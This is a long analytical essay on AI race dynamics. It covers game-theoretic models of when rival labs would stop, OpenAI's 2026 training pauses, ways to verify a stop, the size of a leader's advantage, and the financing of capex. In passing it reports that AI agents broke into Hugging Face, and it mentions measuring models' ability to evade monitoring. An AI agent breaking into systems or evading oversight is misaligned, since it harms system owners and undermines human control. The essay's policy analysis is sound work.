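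A rate of 1/15 corresponds to an average delay of fifteen years. With that delay, there is only one chance in 16 that the news will arrive before the disaster, but this is enough for a firm to stop first because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The example is extreme, as a hazard rate of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the critical delay falls to seven years. It becomes short only when the danger barely exceeds the growth of profits and a rival's progress does little harm. With λ at 0.51 and β at 0.01, for instance, it is about five months.

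Slow news alone is therefore a weak explanation for a race that never ends. The more basic obstacle, as in the pacing model, is that firms that care only about profits want to stop only when the risk of disaster is high, here above 39% a year.

A delay in detecting a stop postpones stopping more than it prevents it. Above the critical rate, some firm would rather stop than race forever, but each would rather stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing while its rival stands still, and stops only when it has proof that the rival has stopped. The result is a war of attrition in which each firm waits for the other to stop first. The next table compares stopping first with stopping second at the moment one firm stops, again in years of current profit.

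| Average delay | Stops first | Stops second | Gain from being second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 7.7 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 | 0.5 |

The firms are competing for the amount in the last column, which is largest when news takes a year or two to arrive. Every year of racing together costs each firm the equivalent of 7.5 years of current profit. When news is fast, the gain from holding out is too small to justify a long wait, so one firm soon gives way. Fudenberg and Koh prove that with fast enough news, the average overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the delay. Their general limit is conservative. With the numbers used here, it applies only when the average delay is under about 19 days, and it allows an overshoot of up to five months if news takes a week and 16 days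 if it takes a day.

### When the rival may never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop once the rival had proof. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that either firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They call this type "crazy", borrowing an idea from older work on reputation. A rational firm would also behave this way if it were playing Deadlock or thought the danger was small.

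A willing firm can stop on a date when it expects its rival to stop too, or it can stop first and hope the rival follows. Either way, it loses 0.44 if the rival never stops, because racing is worth 1.18 and an unanswered stop is worth 0.74. With a willing rival, stopping together is worth 10, but the firm could instead keep racing until the rival has demonstrably stopped, so its gain is only the amount by which 10 exceeds the value of stopping second. The gain from stopping first is measured against racing forever.

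This produces three zones of trust, where trust means a firm's confidence that its rival is willing to stop. The last column is for an average delay of two years.

| Trust | Possible outcomes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Both firms race forever in every equilibrium | Below 9% |
| Medium | Willing firms all stop at once, or all race forever | 9–17% |
| High | Endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium | Above 17% |

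In the high zone, two willing firms may still fail to stop, since each may wait for the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that the probability of this failure is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. These odds are the chance that the rival is willing divided by the chance that it isn't. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing, the probability of failure is at most 4.4% with a two-year delay.

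The percentages are low because the disaster is so likely. With a one-year delay, a firm must be about 11% confident that its rival would follow before endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, it would have to be 25% confident. Instant news would lower the required confidence, but a firm in the original example still wouldn't stop first unless it were at least 4.7% sure that its rival would follow.

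Faster monitoring can also do harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is a one in twelve chance that its rival is willing. An unwilling rival is then eleven times as likely as a willing one, so the gain from a willing rival must be at least eleven times the 0.44 loss from an unwilling one, or about 4.8.

| Average delay | Gain from stopping together rather than waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first rather than racing forever | Result |
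|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5.9 | 1.0 | Willing firms can stop together |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Every equilibrium races forever |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | Stopping first can pay |

With a four-year delay, waiting for proof is so long and dangerous that a willing firm does better to stop on the expected date. With a one-year delay, waiting is short and safe enough to be tempting, so each firm waits for the other and the joint stop collapses. If the delay is shorter still, stopping early becomes worthwhile because it brings a quick response. In this example, cooperation is impossible for any delay between about 7 and 28 months.

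With a six-month delay, a willing firm can again stop and a willing rival can follow, but the guarantee against endless racing is weak because a one-in-twelve chance that the rival is willing is only just above the threshold. Under the formula, two willing firms could still have up to a 90% chance of racing forever. That limit would fall below 1% if each were 50% confident in the other. More trust would therefore help much more here than a further cut in the delay.

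Faster news does damage by destroying a joint stop, so two companies that have never agreed on a date lose nothing when it becomes easier to check on each other. Governments that had negotiated a simultaneous halt would have more to fear, and might want monitoring that is faster than the middle range in place before the agreed date.

### What rivals could see in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 come closest to testing these ideas. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, the company disclosed on 18 August that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, gives two causes, the agents'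 break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the hacking ability OpenAI classes as critical.

Outsiders learned of the slowdown within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was holding Astra back, and a White House official said the company had volunteered its plans to the administration. But outsiders knew only what OpenAI had told them. In the model, news of a stop can only come from a firm that has stopped, whereas a real laboratory could have made the same announcement to lull its competitors and carried on training.

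No other laboratory paused after OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), whose headline treats the pause as a swerve in a game of chicken, reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. This could mean that Anthropic was a player that would not stop, but it could equally mean that the danger depended on each company's precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms share one hazard, set by the leader's technology, so a reason for one firm to stop is also a reason for the other. A fault in OpenAI's safeguards would not give Anthropic a reason to stop.

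The pause was also temporary, so a rival had little to respond to. Stopping in *Racing to Ruin* is final, and Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting to future work. If firms could restart, a firm that stopped could resume after a month if its rival didn't stop too, so it would lose far less by stopping first than in the tables above. But a rival that expected the firm to resume would learn little from the stop and would be less inclined to stop in return.

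Repeated pauses might still build trust. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A firm determined never to stop would avoid such a setback if it could. But a pause is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate, because a firm with no interest in cooperation might also halt training to protect itself.

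Anthropic's record suggests the opposite. The company had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. According to Axios' August report on Astra, it withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing the problem of one developer pausing alone. In the model, pausing alone is the unanswered stop, worth 0.74. Withdrawing the promise may have been a sensible response to low trust, but it also gave rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to stop.

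Firms in such a race normally keep their progress secret. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can make an interim breakthrough before the final innovation and must decide whether to disclose it. When the reward for winning is very large, they tend to conceal it. A rival's silence is then hard to interpret, because its best models may be far ahead of those it sells, or it may have stopped improving them.

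Examining released models is becoming less useful for detecting a stop. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models. On METR's largely software-based tests, the length of task that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. It would nearly quadruple during a seven-month delay, which is at the short end of the range in which cooperation failed above.

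### A yardstick that each company reads for itself

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a perplexity figure that might serve as a common limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, which developers train it to do in a first stage called pretraining. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments, and lower is better. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

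The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If loss is measured using natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Under the chief scientist's proposal, companies would adopt limits based on loss and other measures, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone.

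Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's call for limits on superintelligence. Constantin notes that their post doesn't name a first limit, anyone to check that companies keep to it, or a consequence for a company that doesn't. The post may be enough as a promise about OpenAI's own conduct, but it leaves out most of the information the model requires rivals to have.

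Loss has some appeal as a measure because it is a single number that falls steadily. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, calls it an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also published the company's own loss curve in return for OpenAI's. But each company measures loss on its own private code, so the two scales can't be compared, as the Rupture Brief notes, and an outsider can't recalculate either figure.

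Loss also misses whatever a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan illustrated this with an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
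| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores below both o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A company could therefore fully comply with a limit on loss and keep making its models stronger through reinforcement learning.

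This is a worse problem than delay, because a delayed signal is at least true when it comes. A firm that kept racing could meet a limit on loss as easily as one that had stopped, so its rivals would see the same number either way and have no reason to become more confident that it had stopped. Kaplan adds that companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

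Kaplan would combine several measures, covering a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Using more measures makes it harder for a company to keep racing while satisfying all of them. But it also gives companies more to argue about when the measures disagree, as loss and the index do for GPT-4.5.

### Evaluators, auditors and chips

An outsider with access to a company could check more than its published numbers. In autumn 2026, METR examined how far AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

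That is a fair reason for a company in a race to give, but it points to a problem for any monitoring scheme, because the details that would convince a competitor would often help that competitor too. METR also found that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

A stop may be easier to certify than a rate of progress. Rivals only need to know whether a company is training a stronger model, and an evaluator could tell them that without revealing the company's methods. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator, but that may be easier than trusting each other, especially if the same evaluator had access to every company.

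Computing power may provide the best physical evidence of a stop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide it between uses, how much of their research is done by AI and how well they oversee their AI agents. A company that stopped training stronger models would have to use its chips for something else or leave them idle, and either would show up in the figures. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. The weakness is that someone has to decide whether a given experiment is safety research, an improvement to an existing product or the start of its successor.

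The US government has begun to set requirements for AI companies, but none yet for verifying a stop. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

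An audit of internal controls checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures. It might not reveal whether the company had stopped training, and competitors might not learn of a stop even if the audit did. The auditors could shorten the delay considerably if the standards required them to confirm when large training runs start and end. No Chinese developer is among the six, so the arrangement can't address the objection American companies raise most often.

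### What would settle the matter

A blind trial could measure how well auditors detect a stop. A company would agree with one evaluator to halt a large training run, or to leave it running, on a date known only to the two of them. Auditors with the access proposed for a real agreement would then report whether they thought the run had stopped. Repeated trials would give the average delay in detecting a stop and the rate of false reports, which *Racing to Ruin* assumes to be zero. If auditors could detect a halt within a few weeks and seldom made mistakes, slow detection would no longer be a good reason for refusing to stop. If reinforcement learning could go on unnoticed for months, the sceptics would have a strong case even if all the rivals wanted to stop.

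No instrument can show in advance what a company will do, so trust requires a different test. The next unilateral pause could provide one if an outside evaluator confirmed when it began, the company published its conditions for resuming, and rivals had said beforehand what evidence would lead them to pause as well. A rival that paused on receiving that evidence would show that it had been waiting for it. If the rival carried on instead, that would show that a lack of monitoring had not been what kept it from stopping, and that it either saw less danger than it had claimed or preferred to keep racing.

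## How much of the prize goes to the winner?

A firm with proof that its rival has stopped may still carry on because it expects to gain by finishing ahead. That gain depends on how much more first place is worth than second, and the models make very different assumptions about this. The basic war of attrition and the all-pay auction give the winner everything. The BIS paper assumes that a few dominant positions bring in most of the revenue, while a Tullock contest divides the prize in proportion to spending. The next table reworks examples from earlier sections with a more valuable second place.

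| Model | Large gap | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| War of attrition, each firm losing $100 billion a year | Winning is worth $600 billion more than losing: three years on average | $200 billion more: one year |
| Tullock contest, four firms, $1 trillion | Spending decides the whole prize: firms spend $750 billion | Firms share half equally whatever they spend: $375 billion |
| Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 10 | First place is worth 100 and second 20: prisoner's dilemma | Second place is worth 60: stag hunt |
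| Roussel and colleagues, level states, C = 1 | The loser gets nothing: both race | The loser gets half: both race or both pause |
| *Racing to Ruin*, market shares | γ = 1: up to a 78% chance of disaster | γ = 0: 22% |
| Winning, losing and disaster, q = 0.05 | Losing is as bad as winning is good: both race unwillingly | Losing costs nothing: both race willingly |

The game of winning, losing and disaster is the exception, because a firm's gain from being the only one to race doesn't depend on how bad defeat is. Making defeat less bad can end a race driven by fear of losing, but it won't stop firms that expect to profit from racing.

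The reason the gap shrinks also matters. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh vary how much a rival's progress harms a firm's profits. More harm widens the gap between leader and follower, but it doesn't change the ceiling, which is the furthest point firms reach when each can see the other stop. A firm at the ceiling considers what it would gain by moving ahead of a rival that stands still, and the harm the rival has already done is the same whether or not the firm moves. The ceiling therefore depends on the reward for pulling ahead. The harm from being behind starts to matter when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped.

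If second place were worth more than first, G would be negative in the RAND model. Each country would then do best to keep the baseline pace whatever its rival did, so the countries would need no agreement. Abraham and colleagues mention such a second-mover advantage as a possible extension of their model.

### The case for a large gap

Building a frontier model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers can have the lowest cost per customer. The same model can check code, edit text and plan holidays. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that as costs rise, these economies of scale and scope push the industry towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several.

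Suppose customers pay developers $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $20 billion a year. The market can support five developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while the $100 billion margin only doubles, the market can support three. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading systems roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. But the market is growing too, and they don't know whether it will grow faster than the cost.

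In many online platform markets, firms entered and lost heavily for years before one or a few survived to earn monopoly profits. AI could follow the same course, but chatbots lack the network effects that helped the platforms, because users gain little when other people join. Habit may still keep users with the leader. Their data also helps the leader, though it isn't the main source of better models.

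AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than any of this. A laboratory with better internal models can develop the next generation sooner, and Korinek and Vipra think it may pull further and further ahead if progress doesn't become harder too quickly. A simple equation shows how much depends on that condition. Let capability *u* grow at the rate

d*u*/d*t* = *u*^φ,

where φ measures how strongly capability feeds back into research. A follower starts four months later and takes the same path. If φ is ½, the leader is 2.25 times as capable as the follower after one year and only 1.15 times as capable after five. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio never changes. If φ is 2, capability becomes infinite on a certain date. The leader is then 1.3 times as capable a year before that date, and five times as capable a month before it. The follower is four months behind in every case,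 so a lag in months can't show whether a lead is becoming decisive.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that the feedback will be strong enough to create a lasting advantage. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual bottlenecks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, judged in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) that the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, which could widen the gap between developers with more computing power and those with less.

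For a state, the extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a technological lead sufficient for "complete world domination". The writer Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes two ways a superintelligence might provide this advantage. It might cripple an adversary's command systems through cyberattacks, or improve itself until its owner had an insurmountable scientific lead. Either would have to happen before the follower caught up.

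### How long a lead lasts

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4. Ratings based on users' choices gave the top model only a 58% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

*The Warring States Period*, an investor's essay from 2026, counts ten laboratories working at scale: five in the United States, four in China and one in France (Mistral). Its author had expected that the need for capital would concentrate the industry, but underestimated how willing investors would be to finance challengers. OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate in funding and revenue.

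Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show publicly how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of this lag, using an index that combines many tests and a separate index of hacking ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of the lag in hacking ability. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a much shorter lag for Chinese models in general.

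| Follower | Ability and period | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General, October 2025 | About 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | General, January–May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | General, since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | General, spring 2026 | 2–3 | Graylin |
| Open-weight models | Hacking, August 2026 | 4–7 | Semafor |
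| Open-weight models | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

Graylin gives no method for the estimate of two to three months, so Epoch AI's measurements are the better guide. They suggest the general gap widened slightly between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The longer lags in hacking come from different tests, so they aren't evidence that it widened further.

As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all these figures give the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the follower may take longer than that to reach the leader's current level. A given lag also means a bigger difference in ability when progress is faster. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, as METR found, a follower four months behind can handle tasks less than half as long as the leader can. At seven months, the fraction is about a quarter. Comparisons of released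 models also leave out any models the leaders keep for internal use.

Followers catch up partly because knowledge leaks. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which spends extra computation on a problem before it answers. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

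Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct way to catch up. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold. That probably isn't enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as its Chinese rivals MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Small models also learn less from distillation. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

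If the leader paused, followers that copy it would lose a source of progress, so its lead would shrink more slowly than in a model where each firm advances independently. Racing ahead would give those followers more to copy.

### What second place earns

A follower with a good model may still earn very little from it. Suppose customers value an answer from the leader's model at $10 and one from the follower's at $9, and each answer costs $2 to produce. If the follower cuts its price to $2, the leader can charge just under $3 and keep every customer. The follower then earns nothing, and the leader earns only about $1 per answer, which is the difference in value between the two models' answers. Both firms may earn too little to pay for their next models.

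In the limiting case, called Bertrand competition, the products are interchangeable and price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to this in 2024. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers believed the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

Prices in 2026 suggest that models are not fully interchangeable. According to Graylin, Chinese models launched early in the year performed within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. If customers had considered them interchangeable, few would have paid the higher price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer,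 compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". The market may therefore support one group of developers for difficult tasks and another for routine ones.

Surveys of business customers also show room for several developers. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, found that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic had 32% and Google 20%. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. Measuring spending rather than use may partly explain the higher figure. Both surveys found Anthropic and Google gaining share, and a16z reported strong growth in spending on all three developers. In Menlo's survey the leader had changed, but the market was still concentrated, with the top three accounting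 for 77% of use.

Market share doesn't show whether a developer can cover its costs. Chinese laboratories are close behind OpenAI and Anthropic in ability, but they earn much less and their revenue has grown more slowly. *The Warring States Period* notes that they can't charge premium prices, and that the companies hosting their open models for Western customers keep a significant part of the income.

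A trailing developer can also make money from sources other than its models. When earlier versions of Grok had fallen behind, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rented spare computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Alphabet for $920 million a month. Together, the two deals bring in about $26 billion a year, which could help pay for another attempt to build a frontier model. The essay's author doubts that such high rents will last.

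### Whether there is a finishing line

The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and compared the task to the space race. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI development has no endpoint like the Moon landing. They expect each side to keep gaining new capabilities and the other to copy them soon after. In their view, a country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They argue that policymakers who have that in mind should say so openly.

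Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades. They cite stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that make advanced chips, both of which depend on manufacturing knowledge that is hard to copy. They think AI spreads more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But AI also depends on advanced chips, so a country might keep a lasting lead in computing power even if each new model's advantage is brief.

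Firms can have an incentive to race even without a finishing line. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, nobody ever wins, but firms may race forever because each step ahead raises their profits. Removing the finishing line does make cooperation easier in the repeated RAND game, which ends when AGI arrives. As the chance of AGI arriving in any round approaches zero, restraint holds if the two countries earn more per round at the baseline pace than when both accelerate.

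Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, because each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent. In a stag hunt, such talk would make each side less confident that the other would pause, possibly so much that pausing no longer makes sense.

They make a different argument about superintelligence. They accept that it could bring enormous strategic advantages, but object that deploying it before anyone can reliably control it would be reckless. This objection is about the risk of disaster, so the gap between first and second place could still be very large. *Against racing to AGI*, by contrast, argues that the winner of a race to AGI might not gain a decisive advantage.

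Sam Roggeveen, writing for the Lowy Institute, thinks the size of the winner's prize depends on the kind of rivalry. The Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear that getting the bomb second, third or fourth mattered as much during the Cold War. The United States and China are not at war, so the Cold War may be the closer comparison, unless AI proves to be a more powerful weapon than the bomb.

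Military institutions may also be too slow to use a short lead. Graylin says that approving a model for classified American military work can take more than a year, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old. A four-month lead would end before such an approval came through. But governments might move much faster with a weapon they thought was decisive.

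The commercial evidence can't settle this question. A lead of a few months may be too short to keep customers who can switch back, but long enough for an attack from which a rival state never recovers. A company could also dominate the market for AI without giving its government any way to disarm a nuclear power. The stakes differ too, since a company can lose at most its business, while a state may fear for its survival. Graylin therefore treats the commercial competition as a repeated stag hunt and the security competition as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

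### What would show that second place is viable

The clearest commercial evidence that the prize is shared would be a developer that trailed for several generations of models and still paid for each new one from its own sales. Funding from a profitable parent or from investors wouldn't count, because it could reflect a belief that the developer will eventually win. Other useful evidence would be whether customers stay when their supplier loses the lead, and whether a follower can charge them more than it costs to serve them. If prices rose after several developers had left and no newcomer appeared, that would suggest the market had tipped towards the survivors.

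Evaluators could test whether AI research is producing a runaway leader by giving the same tasks to each laboratory's best internal model every few months. They would need to compare abilities as well as the lag in months. If the leader's advantage stayed about the same for a year or two while AI did a growing share of the research, followers would have good reason to think they could survive. A steady rise in the ratio of the leader's ability to its followers' would support the case for a decisive lead.

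Governments can't safely test a decisive military advantage, but they could test parts of it. In a cyber exercise, attackers with the newest model could face defenders whose model was seven months older. If the defenders usually held out, a seven-month lead would probably not be decisive in cyberwarfare. The trailing country would also want to know whether its nuclear forces could survive an attack. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, which makes them hard to disable with AI-directed cyberattacks, no matter how large the attacker's lead is.

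## How long can the spending be financed?

A firm can compete only while its customers, lenders or shareholders fund its spending, however large the prize. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, at least 75% more, and spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capex since their founding at more than $2 trillion, so about a quarter of it was spent in the first nine months of 2026.

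The companies' statements support these totals, though each company counts slightly different spending. Amazon's $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Microsoft's figure leaves out some of its leases.

The companies have not yet given spending totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly", and Microsoft expects its spending to grow in the fiscal year ending June 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry seriously starts pacing itself.

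Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast twice, but neither cut is evidence that it is limiting its investment. In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it would assume its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. US accounting rules generally treat a lease as a purchase if it covers most of the building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so fewer of the company's future leases will count as capex. This change lowered the forecast to $175 billion, although the company's investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

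The October cut, to about $170 billion, came from suppliers' late deliveries. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Microsoft still expected capex to rise from $45.2 billion to more than $50 billion in the following quarter, which suggests that the company did not want to slow down.

### Cash from the business

Until recently the four companies could pay for all of this spending from what their businesses earned. Their combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. More than half of the fall came in the last quarter, and another drop that size would push the total below zero.

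The table gives each company's position in billions of dollars. Meta's cash flow comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), and most of the share prices come from Chittum.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Expected capex, 2026 | Latest free cash flow | Shares after October results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 | −42.4 (twelve months) | Down about 7% |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | −9.1 (quarter) | Down almost 13% |
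| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | −2.1 (quarter) | Down |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 | +19.6 (April–June) | Up about 4% |

Amazon's business is bringing in more cash than ever, but its spending has grown faster. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that operating cash flow rose by 29% in a year, to $168.3 billion. That is about $38 billion more, while net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, or about $2.50 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow.

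If Amazon's operating cash flow grew by another 29%, it would reach $217 billion, enough to cover the past year's purchases of about $211 billion. Amazon could therefore soon afford its present spending without outside money, but it may not be able to afford further growth. If Amazon's purchases rose by 35%, roughly what a trillion-dollar year for the four companies would require, it would be $67 billion short.

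By contrast, Meta's AI spending is already reducing its profit. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose by 26% in the third quarter while costs rose by 68%, so operating income fell by 37%. The company still raised the lower end of its capex forecast by $5 billion.

Firms with negative free cash flow can still be a long way from running out of money, however. Alphabet's third-quarter shortfall included a European fine and a bill for inventory, so part of it may not recur. Microsoft returned more than $43 billion to shareholders in the year to June, and it could cut those payouts before it had to borrow.

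### Lenders and shareholders

Companies that outspend their cash flow can borrow or sell shares. *Financing the AI boom*, a 2026 BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, described the shift to debt as it was beginning. The large technology firms entered the boom with less debt than other companies, which gives them room to borrow. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related firms, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. That total is less than the four companies now spend in a quarter, and it includes loans to data and cloud firms. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the loans could reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

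These loans run for 4.7 years on average, while Alphabet assumes a useful life of six years for its servers. A company that buys servers with such a loan has to repay or refinance it while the servers are still in use. If the company needs to refinance, lenders can decide whether to keep funding its spending in the race.

For now, lenders apparently see AI firms as ordinary risks. They charge these firms 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Share prices, however, imply extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues infer that lenders may be underestimating the danger or shareholders overestimating the returns. But both could be right. Shareholders may be paying for a small chance of enormous profit, which lenders have no reason to care about because they never earn more than the agreed interest.

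Selling shares was also unlikely to be a timely or cheap way to raise money, according to the bulletin. Since then, SpaceX has raised $75 billion and Anthropic a record $81.3 billion by going public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). SpaceX also builds rockets, so not all of its money is for AI. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Google also announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

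It is hard to tell from past investment booms when this one must end. Spending on US data centres and chip factories was about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom were more than five times as large relative to their economies. AI investment has grown a great deal since that comparison, but a country can evidently finance a much bigger boom. In the cases that Aldasoro and colleagues studied, GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when the boom ended.

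### What AI earns

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. The four large companies' 2026 capex is about seven times that. The ratio makes the spending look worse than it is, because data centres earn money for years and serve many other customers. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in its last fiscal year came from customers other than frontier developers.

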